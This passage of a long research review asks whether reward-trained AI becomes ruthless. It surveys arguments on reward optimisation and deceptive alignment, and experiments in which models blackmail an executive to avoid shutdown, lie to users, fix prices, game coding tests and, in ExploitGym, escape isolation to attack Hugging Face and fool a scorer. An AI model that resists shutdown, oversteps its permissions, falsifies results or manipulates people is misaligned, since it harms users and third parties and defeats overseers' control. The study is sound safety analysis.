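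Byrnes answers that character training relies on patterns learned in pretraining. A model told to be honest produces honest text because, in human writing, people who promise honesty are usually honest afterwards. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. So the further a model moves from human writing, the less reason we have to expect character training to work.

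Developers could instead use a judge that stays fixed while the model changes. Byrnes thinks a strong learner would find ways to fool it. In 2022, researchers trained a program to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. If developers use the judge only gently so that the model doesn't learn to fool it, Byrnes expects the judge to be too weak to correct a drifting model.

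This exchange doesn't settle the matter. Byrnes has identified a real dependence on pretraining, but his conclusion holds only if the models drift so far that human words no longer guide them. The commenter's optimism is justified only if developers notice the drift before that point. Much depends on how far people let the models learn without human supervision, and no company has to remove that supervision entirely.

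### Does a trained system want its reward?

Byrnes's planner searches for outcomes it has learned to value. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne went further, assuming that a capable agent would come to want the reward signal itself. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, rejected that assumption for a large class of systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For an agent trained to fetch and eat pizza, this means choosing reward and no pizza over pizza and no reward. Turner denies that training usually produces such agents, because of what reward does inside the algorithm. In its simplest version, known as REINFORCE, each action changes the network's parameters by

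learning rate × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The last factor, starting with ∇, is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that action more likely. A large R produces a large step in that direction, and a negative R produces a step the other way. The network doesn't have to know about R or aim for it. When the agent gets its pizza, the update strengthens whatever computation led it there, whether that was a desire for pizza, a habit of turning left, or a desire for reward. If the agent has never tampered with the computer that issues the rewards, no update has ever made tampering more likely.

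Turner accepts that training selects for high reward but denies that the trained system therefore wants reward. An agent that acts on habits strengthened by training might never think to try Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the piece of paper.

A later forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, records the pseudonymous writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, is rewarded for winning and looks ahead for the moves most likely to win. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his claim to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. With that limit, he and Byrnes disagree much less than their titles suggest, because they are describing different kinds of system.

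Turner's argument is harder to apply to language models. Developers often train them with the kind of methods he had in mind, but their training data also includes a great deal of text about reinforcement learning. Unlike a simple game-playing agent, they therefore have a concept of reward that training could strengthen. People often ask Turner whether he has changed his mind now that language models cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing the answers the tests expect into their code. He replies that finding unintended solutions to a task is different from pursuing reward for its own sake. The distinction is sound, although the customer receives code that doesn't work in both cases.

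### Many habits instead of one goal

If reward strengthens whatever worked, training may leave a system with many separate habits and no single goal. Turner and others have developed this idea as "shard theory", in which a shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. A machine trained to pick red apples, for example, may learn only to pick red things. It would earn a high reward in training but be useless in an orchard of green apples, so it would not be maximising apples.

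Another reason to doubt that training produces fanatics is that it works by making small changes and keeping those that help. A paint-making AI that harms a few people unnoticed might earn more reward, but one that harms hundreds gets switched off, and only one that defeats everybody would collect an enormous reward. Training can't reach that last AI in small steps, because the versions in between get deleted. Repeated deletion should instead produce systems that let their owners switch them off.

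That argument holds well for systems that learn by trial and error but poorly for planners, which can foresee the gains on the far side of the valley without crossing it first. It also doesn't rule out harms on the near side, such as the headphone agent's lie, which is small, profitable and rarely noticed, and which this kind of training would therefore keep.

Having many goals does not make a system kind either. Byrnes remarks that an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. He thinks the danger comes from a lack of concern for people, and a system with many habits can lack that concern as easily as a system with one goal. The view that training produces many habits therefore weakens the case that it produces a strict maximiser, but not the case that it produces an indifferent agent.

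### The money pump

A separate argument for expecting a maximiser, inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky, does not rely on studying training. Its premises are that an agent can be exploited if it doesn't maximise expected utility (the expected score of its actions), and that a highly capable AI would not be open to exploitation. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument premise by premise.

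Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana. It pays another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again and is three pence poorer. A trader who repeats this a thousand times makes £30. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

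The agent's preferences violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Transitivity is one of four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. Independence requires that a preference for A over B survive when both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough. Mathematicians have proved that any agent that obeys all four acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument then needs three premises:

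1. *Exploitability*: anyone who breaks one of the axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss.
2. *Avoidance*: a highly capable AI will not be open to such trades.
3. *Informativeness*: knowing that an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The exploitability argument fails for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a little extra safety for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a certain loss.

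He responds to the avoidance argument by pointing out that successful organisations break the axioms all the time. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Companies still decide by vote, presumably because hardly anyone can use such cycles to pump money out of them. A swindler would need to know the preferences, own the right goods, and have no easier way to cheat, and fraud is usually easier. Perfect consistency also requires calculations that quickly become impossible in a detailed world. Developers might do better to spend the effort on teaching the AI about finance.

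The theorem is uninformative because it puts no limit on what the agent values. The agent with the apple might value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two, in which case its three pence bought what it valued most each time. With enough freedom to choose the values, we can describe any behaviour as maximising something.

Bales defends a weaker conclusion, that developers' efforts to make AI capable will probably push it towards consistency, especially in situations that it meets often and in which somebody might exploit it. This seems right, and it lends some support to the view that capable systems will come to resemble maximisers, but it gives no reason to expect them to be Machiavellian. An agent that maximised the welfare of everyone on Earth would satisfy all four axioms and be as safe from the fruit trader as a Machiavellian agent would.

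### Goals that training could teach by accident

The answer therefore depends on which goals training produces. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that ordinary training methods could give a model harmful goals. They consider a very capable model that developers pretrain and then train by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on human judgements. They don't assume that anyone builds in a planner or that the model maximises perfectly. In their sense, a system has goals if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently chooses actions it expects to lead to the outcomes it favours. A single network could learn to do all this, although they say that how far existing systems do so is an open question.

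Some researchers expect capable models to learn goals that apply well beyond their training. OpenAI trained an early model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" is a simpler rule than "follow instructions in English", and learning tends to favour simple rules. In the same way, a goal learned on small tasks might carry over to larger and longer ones.

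Ngo and colleagues give three reasons why the goal might be bad. One is that people sometimes reward the wrong thing consistently. In one experiment, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A model that gets many such rewards might learn to aim at being convincing. Another reason is that a model might learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the number its supervisor records, which is the possibility Turner doubts.

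A model might also learn a goal that only correlated with reward during training. In a small game, agents earned reward by opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. Many real tasks require money or other resources, so a model could learn to pursue resources for their own sake in the same way.

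Further training ought to correct such goals, but it may correct only the short-term ones. A model with a harmful short-term goal will pursue it, earn a low reward and change. A model with a harmful long-term goal, if it understands that it is in training, has reason to behave perfectly until training ends. That behaviour earns a high reward, so training leaves the goal in place or even strengthens it. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The mechanism requires a model that already has a long-term goal and knows a good deal about its situation, so it does more to explain how such a goal could survive training than how it would arise.

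This account is more careful than Byrnes's about the third claim, that the system pursues its goal without restraint. The paper accepts that a model could learn several goals at once, including honesty and harmlessness, and that these might conflict in new situations, as human drives do. It still treats deploying a power-seeking AI as an unacceptable risk. It mainly analyses other people's findings and acknowledges that many of its concepts remain informal. The paper makes harmful goals plausible but doesn't show how strong they would be compared with the good ones.

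### Observations that would tell the views apart

The most direct test is to give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks whose reward ignores other people, then compare how the copies treat people in unrelated situations. Byrnes's view implies that the copies should become more ruthless as their abilities come to depend more on reward. He has the impression that reinforcement learning pushes language models in this direction, but he gives no measurements. If a model still treated people well after reward had clearly taught it most of what it could do, that would count strongly against his view. Adding character training to half of the copies would show whether it can still counteract ruthlessness as the amount of reinforcement learning increases.

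Testing Turner's claim requires a situation where pursuing reward and doing the task lead to different actions, as in the choice between pizza and reward. An agent is not a reward optimiser if it finishes its work when it knows that nobody will score it, but it probably is one if it abandons the work to alter its own score.

Moving a system to a new setting helps distinguish its habits from its goals. Suppose the headphone agent, after long training on sales, starts raising money for a hospital. If it has only habits, it may keep claiming that things are waterproof, but if its goal is money, it will drop that lie and find one that works on donors. Several later, related experiments test whether models that learn to cheat on one kind of task then behave badly elsewhere.

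A deceptively aligned model should behave differently in training and in use. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell without error which news articles were too recent to have been in its training data. So even a model from 2023 had one of the abilities that such deception requires, though this doesn't show that it had any motive to deceive. To test for the motive, researchers would have to vary the clues that a model could use to recognise a test, and check whether its conduct gets worse as the clues disappear.

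## Experiments that reward agents for winning

Several research groups have built settings in which an agent can raise its score by harming others, and counted how often it does so. An agent may cause harm because it was trained on the score, because of the instructions it received, or because the game offers few decent ways to win. Only harm caused by training is direct evidence about whether reward turns a system into something like a Machiavellian maximiser. It also matters how many points the agent would lose by behaving decently, because an agent that harms people for a tiny gain gives their welfare less weight than one that does so only for a large gain.

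### 134 text adventures

MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark that Pan, Chan and colleagues published in 2023, is a collection of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. The games award points for progress, and labels on the scenes record three kinds of conduct:

- *Power-seeking* adds up what the agent gains in physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.
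- *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off.
- *Ethical violations* are acts that break one of 13 kinds of moral rule, such as those against deception, stealing, killing and spying.

Each total covers a whole playthrough, and researchers scale it so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The labels are crude. Disutility counts scenes, so an insult counts as much as a massacre. The labels are also fixed in advance for each choice, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, so a lie counts the same whether the agent told it for profit or picked it by accident.

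In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran several kinds of agent on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. For each game, they trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for 50,000 steps to estimate how many points each available action would eventually bring. They also tested a language model that had never played the games, LLaMA 2 7B, which is much smaller than the GPT-4 model Pan and colleagues had used. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and lower numbers are better in the other columns.

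| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained on points with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Language model with a moral prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

The agent trained to earn points scored more than twice as many as the agent that played randomly, and did far more harm. The "artificial conscience" is a separate language model that rates how immoral, harmful or power-seeking each action is. During training, it subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of any action it rates above a threshold. This reduced the trained agent's 17.7-point lead over random play by 2 points, and removed about nine tenths of the violations it had committed beyond those of the random agent.

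So in these games, most of the harm gained the agent few points, and it could have behaved decently with little loss. We would expect this from an agent whose objective leaves other people out, since it has no reason to pass up even a tiny gain for their sake. The harm totals could exaggerate the effect, because an agent that survives longer in a story has more chances to do wrong. But the agent with the conscience scored almost as many points, so longer survival probably explains only a small part of the difference.

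Mujtaba and colleagues also tried to correct the agent after training. Their method mixes the trained agent's choices with those of a classifier that detects one kind of wrongdoing, such as deception. When the two had equal influence, violations fell to about a random agent's level, but points fell to 15.6. They call this a necessary trade-off between reward and ethics. I think it mostly reflects the method, since the classifier doesn't take points into account but has half the influence on every choice. The artificial conscience reduced violations nearly as much with a seventh of the loss in points, because the agent could learn other ways to score under the penalty.

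The games cause some of the harm. Mujtaba and colleagues tested an agent that used the benchmark's labels to avoid a given kind of wrongdoing, and its scores for deception and killing were still about a third of the random agent's, presumably because some scenes offer no option that avoids it. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games' writers often offer lying as the alternative to fighting.

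The language model's results are much less informative. It scored barely more than random choice, so it had hardly learned to win. A moral prompt lowered its score by 0.4 points and its violations from 104 to 97, but left its deception unchanged. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used the benchmark with Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, mainly to test how well a second model could detect bad choices. Flaws in the labels and a bias towards options in certain positions limited the results. Neither set of results shows how a frontier model of 2026 would play. The benchmark's best evidence concerns the simple agents trained on points, whose training clearly caused most of the additional harm.

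### Votes and likes

Besides their sales experiment, in which small language models learned from their winning pitches, El and Zou ran two others. In one, the models wrote campaign statements for 20 simulated voters, based on real candidates' biographies. In the other, they wrote social media posts about news articles for 20 simulated readers. El and Zou again instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

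Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked the results for specific faults. "Disinformation" meant any number that was not in the source. For example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and one trained model's post put the number at 80. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which are also common in honest campaigns.

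Training for likes raised the share of Qwen's posts with an invented number from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the trained model won about 57.5% of its contests against the untrained version. Llama also won slightly more contests after the same training, but the share of its posts with invented numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In the election task, both models invented more numbers and used more populist language after training. The paper's abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share "coincides with" 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

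El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by a short biography. The trained models still won more contests. Populism and false sales claims increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The instructions were the same before and after training, so training must have caused the changes. But selecting texts by their score may not have been the reason. The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, and a model that learns from its own writing might drift a little even if the texts were chosen at random. The experiment also doesn't show that honesty loses votes, because it never compares an honest message with a dishonest one that is otherwise equally good. Llama's posts became both more popular and more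 accurate, so honesty doesn't always lose votes.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In a second experiment with simulated people, honesty clearly did lower the score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users. Other language models played the users. Companies have good reason to train on such ratings, which are free to collect and reflect what customers like.

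In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described a temptation to take drugs, steal or become violent, and gave better ratings to replies that encouraged them. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds it was lying about bookings and encouraging drug use.

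Most real people would not reward a counsellor for that, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded it. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest seemed independent. The model learned to encourage the worst impulses of the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice. It did the same in a variant where the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

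Treating the vulnerable users well would have reduced the total reward by at most about 2%, but the reward included no penalty for treating them badly. The headphone agent with a detailed model of its customers similarly lied only to the six who would never complain. Here, though, the system learned from the ratings to look for weak users, even though nobody had told it to do so or built in a model of the users.

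Selective harm is also hard to detect. When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the scores were often no worse than before training, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so the models looked safer than they were.

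Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is a small, real example of the "nearest unblocked strategy", because blocking one way of avoiding a thumbs down led the model to another that the filter did not classify as harmful.

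Williams and colleagues also had one of the models write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when the user's situation made that absurd. A bare maximiser would not need such excuses, but this model produced them, much as a person high in the Dark Factor does. However, a model's written reasoning may not be what determines its answer.

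This experiment gives unusually clear evidence that training caused the harmful behaviour, because the same model in the same role behaved well before training and badly afterwards. Several models from the Gemma-2 family changed in the same way. But the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they admit that one setting, in which users who tried something dangerous enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but mention a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters. The result suggests that if even a few users reward being manipulated, and the model can recognise them, ordinary training may teach it to manipulate them.

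### A year with a vending machine

The next experiment scores models but does not train them on the score. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, gives a language model a simulated vending machine business to run and judges it by how much money it has at the end. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first version, the models showed more incompetence than cunning. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an emergency email about them.

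Later models are much better at business. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year, with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives the headline score as an average over five runs. In the Arena version, several models run competing vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did very well and treated almost everyone badly. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. According to Inc., it weighed the risk of a bad review against the time needed to process the payment, without considering the customer's loss. It later refused many other refunds, and in its review of the year it listed this as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Claude World, an unofficial site about the model, reports that it also got a 40% discount from a supplier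 by falsely claiming to buy from no one else.

It treated its rivals no better. Futurism describes how it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, and months later denied having done so. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to a competitor that was desperate for stock.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that price-fixing was the only one of these practices that remained in the later Opus 4.8, and that it was less frequent. Opus 4.8 also earned less, but its better conduct may have had nothing to do with that. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of the business more than twice as often.

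Claude Fable 5, the next Anthropic model to take the test, returned to the earlier methods. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it planned to turn a rival into a customer who depended on it for stock, so that it could dictate the rival's prices. It also invented a cheaper offer to pressure a supplier. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

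In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that during the test, it made up competing bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 earned the $11,182 running a vending machine alone, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Many reports say it set the record by betraying its rivals, but they confuse this test with the Arena, where it had rivals. In the Arena it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

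GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other agents to agree on a minimum price, then immediately undercut them. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either of the others. Opus 5 didn't win, but a single round is very little evidence about whether breaking agreements helps an agent win.

Nobody has shown how much of the profit came from misconduct. Hundreds of dollars in unpaid refunds are a small part of a balance in the thousands, but a 40% discount on stock could have raised profit considerably. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark for the same trade, notes more generally that little can be learned from a final balance about why an agent succeeded. The obvious test is to run one model many times with and without a firm rule against lying and compare the balances.

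The cause of the misconduct is also harder to identify than in the training experiments. The game rewards only money, which encourages misconduct. But Opus 4.8 had much the same incentive and mostly behaved well, so something in how Anthropic trained the models must matter too. Andon Labs can observe that difference but cannot tell which part of the training caused it.

### When greed loses

In some simulations, selfishness lowers the agent's own score. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a group of language-model agents share one of three resources, such as a stock of fish, which recovers each month if they leave enough of it. Small models used up every resource within the first month. The largest did better, but none sustained all three resources for the full year in every run. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that the fishery typically collapsed when agents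 took more than 70% of the fish in the first month, and lasted the year when they took less than half. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 managed this, but several smaller models did not.

Overfishing leaves the fishers themselves with less, even though it looks ruthless. The small models failed because they planned badly. The large ones might have succeeded without caring about anyone, since an indifferent agent that thinks ahead also leaves enough fish to breed. So neither result shows whether the models gave any weight to the others' welfare.

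Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models recognise that there can be too much of something. Living things need enough food, warmth and rest, but too much of any of them is harmful. A maximiser of a single quantity always pursues more of it. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through four simple tasks, ten times each, with 100 steps per run, and showed the models their rewards after every step.

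Both models could keep one quantity near a target, but they often failed to do so with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second quantity rise 287 units above its target by step 28. It then consumed that quantity in growing amounts of 10, 15, 20, 25 and so on, with a few interruptions, up to 325. By then the quantity was 10,984 units above its target. In another task, the models divided a harvest between two goods with diminishing returns, much like the agent with ten units earlier in the report. Claude 3.5 Haiku split the harvest fairly evenly for a few steps, drifted towards the first good, and then gave it all ten units for almost all of the remaining 90 steps. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second.

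Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models look balanced but have an underlying bias towards maximising one thing without limit. The runs resemble a paperclip maximiser's, but the models were giving up reward, which was highest near the target or for a balanced harvest. A reward maximiser would have avoided both failures. If the value of the harvest grew as the square root of each total, an even split would have been worth about 49.6, while Claude's was worth 45.2.

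They offer several explanations. One is that confused models fall back on an assumption that more is always better. Another is that developers add different goals together linearly during training, without diminishing returns, which is the mistake that made x + 0.9y so dangerous. A third is that a model may begin to copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. The run that climbed in steps of five fits this last explanation best, because it looks like a continued number sequence. In the published steps from that run, the other quantity stayed close to its target throughout, so the model had not forgotten about it. A later account of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, says only that models "sometimes" neglected one of the two targets.

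Nobody trained the models on these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how reward affects a system. An explicit hint in the prompt to balance the two goods helped a great deal, though not every time. Both models were small and are now old, and the paper gives no overall failure rates. The tasks also involve nobody the models could harm. BioBlue is useful mainly as a warning that an AI can behave like a runaway maximiser without maximising its score, and that this can start after a long period of good behaviour.

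### Are the models playing a part?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that a language model in a simulated business might be playing the ruthless trader that the story seems to call for, just as a kind person may bluff at poker and bankrupt their family at Monopoly. The model's training data includes many stories about ruthless traders. Retail Systems reports that the models in the July Arena knew they were in a simulation. The same doubt applies to tests in which chatbots blackmail invented executives.

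The objection fails for the agents that learned MACHIAVELLI's games from points, because they chose what had scored well and had no concept of a villain to imitate. It is also weak against El and Zou and against Williams and colleagues, who compared each model in the same role before and after training. If a model gave an imaginary drug user good advice before training and bad advice afterwards, the fact that the user was imaginary cannot explain the change.

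It is much stronger for the vending machine. In the earlier example with an honest and a manipulative plan, an agent without fear of detection chose honesty if w, the weight it gives to others' welfare, was above 0.375. Now suppose the agent thinks there is only a probability q that the customers exist. The expected scores become

honest: 100 + 20qw
manipulative: 130 − 60qw

The agent is honest when q × w is above 0.375. If it is certain that the customers are imaginary, it cheats no matter how much it cares about real people. Misconduct in an obvious simulation is therefore poor evidence that a model is indifferent to real people. To test for indifference, the experimenters would have to vary the clues that the customers are invented and see whether the model treats the customers better when they seem more real.

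Still, the differences between models need explaining, since Opus 4.8 could also have played a villain and mostly didn't. The idea that a model is acting is also little comfort to a company that uses it. Lulla and colleagues' work suggested that imitating a ruthless person can itself lead to ruthless behaviour, and an instruction to run a shop for profit may be enough to prompt the imitation. Under the formula, even an agent with w = 1, which values other people's welfare as much as its own profit, will cheat real customers if it believes there is only a one in three chance that they are real.

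## How current models treat people in tests and in use

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents under test attacked real targets, which is harder to excuse as a model only playing a part. By definition, a Machiavellian maximiser maximises, gives others' welfare no weight, predicts people well enough to use them, and has no side constraint that stops it. The two incidents and the laboratory tests that came before them provide different evidence about each of these four parts.

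### Blackmail at an invented company

In the best-known laboratory test, from Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", a model handles email for a fictional firm and is told to pursue a goal such as serving American interests. The emails it reads show that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down for good and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

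*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from such a run. The model argues that a shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests, calls blackmail an "ethical gray area", and decides to go ahead. It clearly understands what would frighten Kyle. Its goal outweighs its objection to blackmail, so the objection is not a side constraint. The evidence that it is maximising is weaker, because the scenario offers only one goal, one threat and one obvious source of leverage.

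It is harder to say whether the model cared about Kyle. In a variant of the test, Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. If the model cared about real people and was only playing a villain, it should have blackmailed him more often when it thought it was in a test. Its behavior looks more like that of an agent that behaves well when it thinks someone is watching, although the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

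Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic blame a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat, so the model had learned little about how to behave when it acts alone with tools. They think it fell back on its pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and AIs often behave badly in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

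Researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. Across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also gave the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, worked as well. In another experiment, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about decent AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

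These results fit a model with an unsettled character better than one with a fixed objective, because advice about other people's dilemmas gives a maximiser no new reason to spare Kyle. Kutasov and colleagues also reject the rival explanation, that training for ability had made Claude ruthless, but their evidence for this is weaker. They observed that behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning. That training used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is only weak evidence about the effects of training that rewards winning.

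### Cheating that spreads

Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), does test rewards for winning. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats earned full reward. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it about its goals, about half of its answers involved deceptive reasoning. When they asked it to help write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

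Ordinary safety training on chat made this model polite in chat, but much of its misconduct remained in agentic tasks, the same gap that Kutasov and colleagues describe. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training. A stranger remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

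So the same reward for the same cheating produced two quite different models. The first result fits Byrnes's prediction that reinforcement learning makes models ruthless, but the second suggests that reward alone was not enough to do so, and that much depended on whether the model had learned to see itself as a cheat. That is closer to imitating a bad character than to maximising. It is still a danger, because developers don't always notice which of their tasks reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

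### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, which proves that it got in. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved that way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, received about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts from OpenAI and reconstructs what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

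Agents given impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but they found one another and set up a message board, which about 1,200 of them used. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about how the exercises were scored. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

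The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings. They held back because they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had used the wrong method. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have had full marks days before they attacked Hugging Face.

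The agents' instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and they made enormous efforts to get around this limit. METR found that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, and at least one agent refused. This is strong evidence that the agents had no effective side constraint. It also suggests that they gave little weight to Hugging Face's interests, since they did a lot of damage for a few possible clues.

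There is much less evidence that the agents were good at using people. Their plans concerned an automated scorer. About a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and in the cases METR saw, their stated reason was to fool the scorer rather than a human.

The agents did not simply maximise their own scores, either. To get information for the others, some ran experiments that could ruin their own exercise. One set up a program to report on the scorer after the agent had stopped running, and reasoned that this would be "altruistic". Agents that made such sacrifices often had little to lose, because the organisers of the experiments recruited those that had little time left or thought their score was already lost. The agent that first proposed these reports removed its own just before submitting because it decided the risk to its exercise was too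 great.

METR's investigation had limits. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and warns that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The investigation did not cover how training had led to the behaviour, though one researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

### A real maintainer

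Later that month, agents targeted people while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on hacking challenges. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

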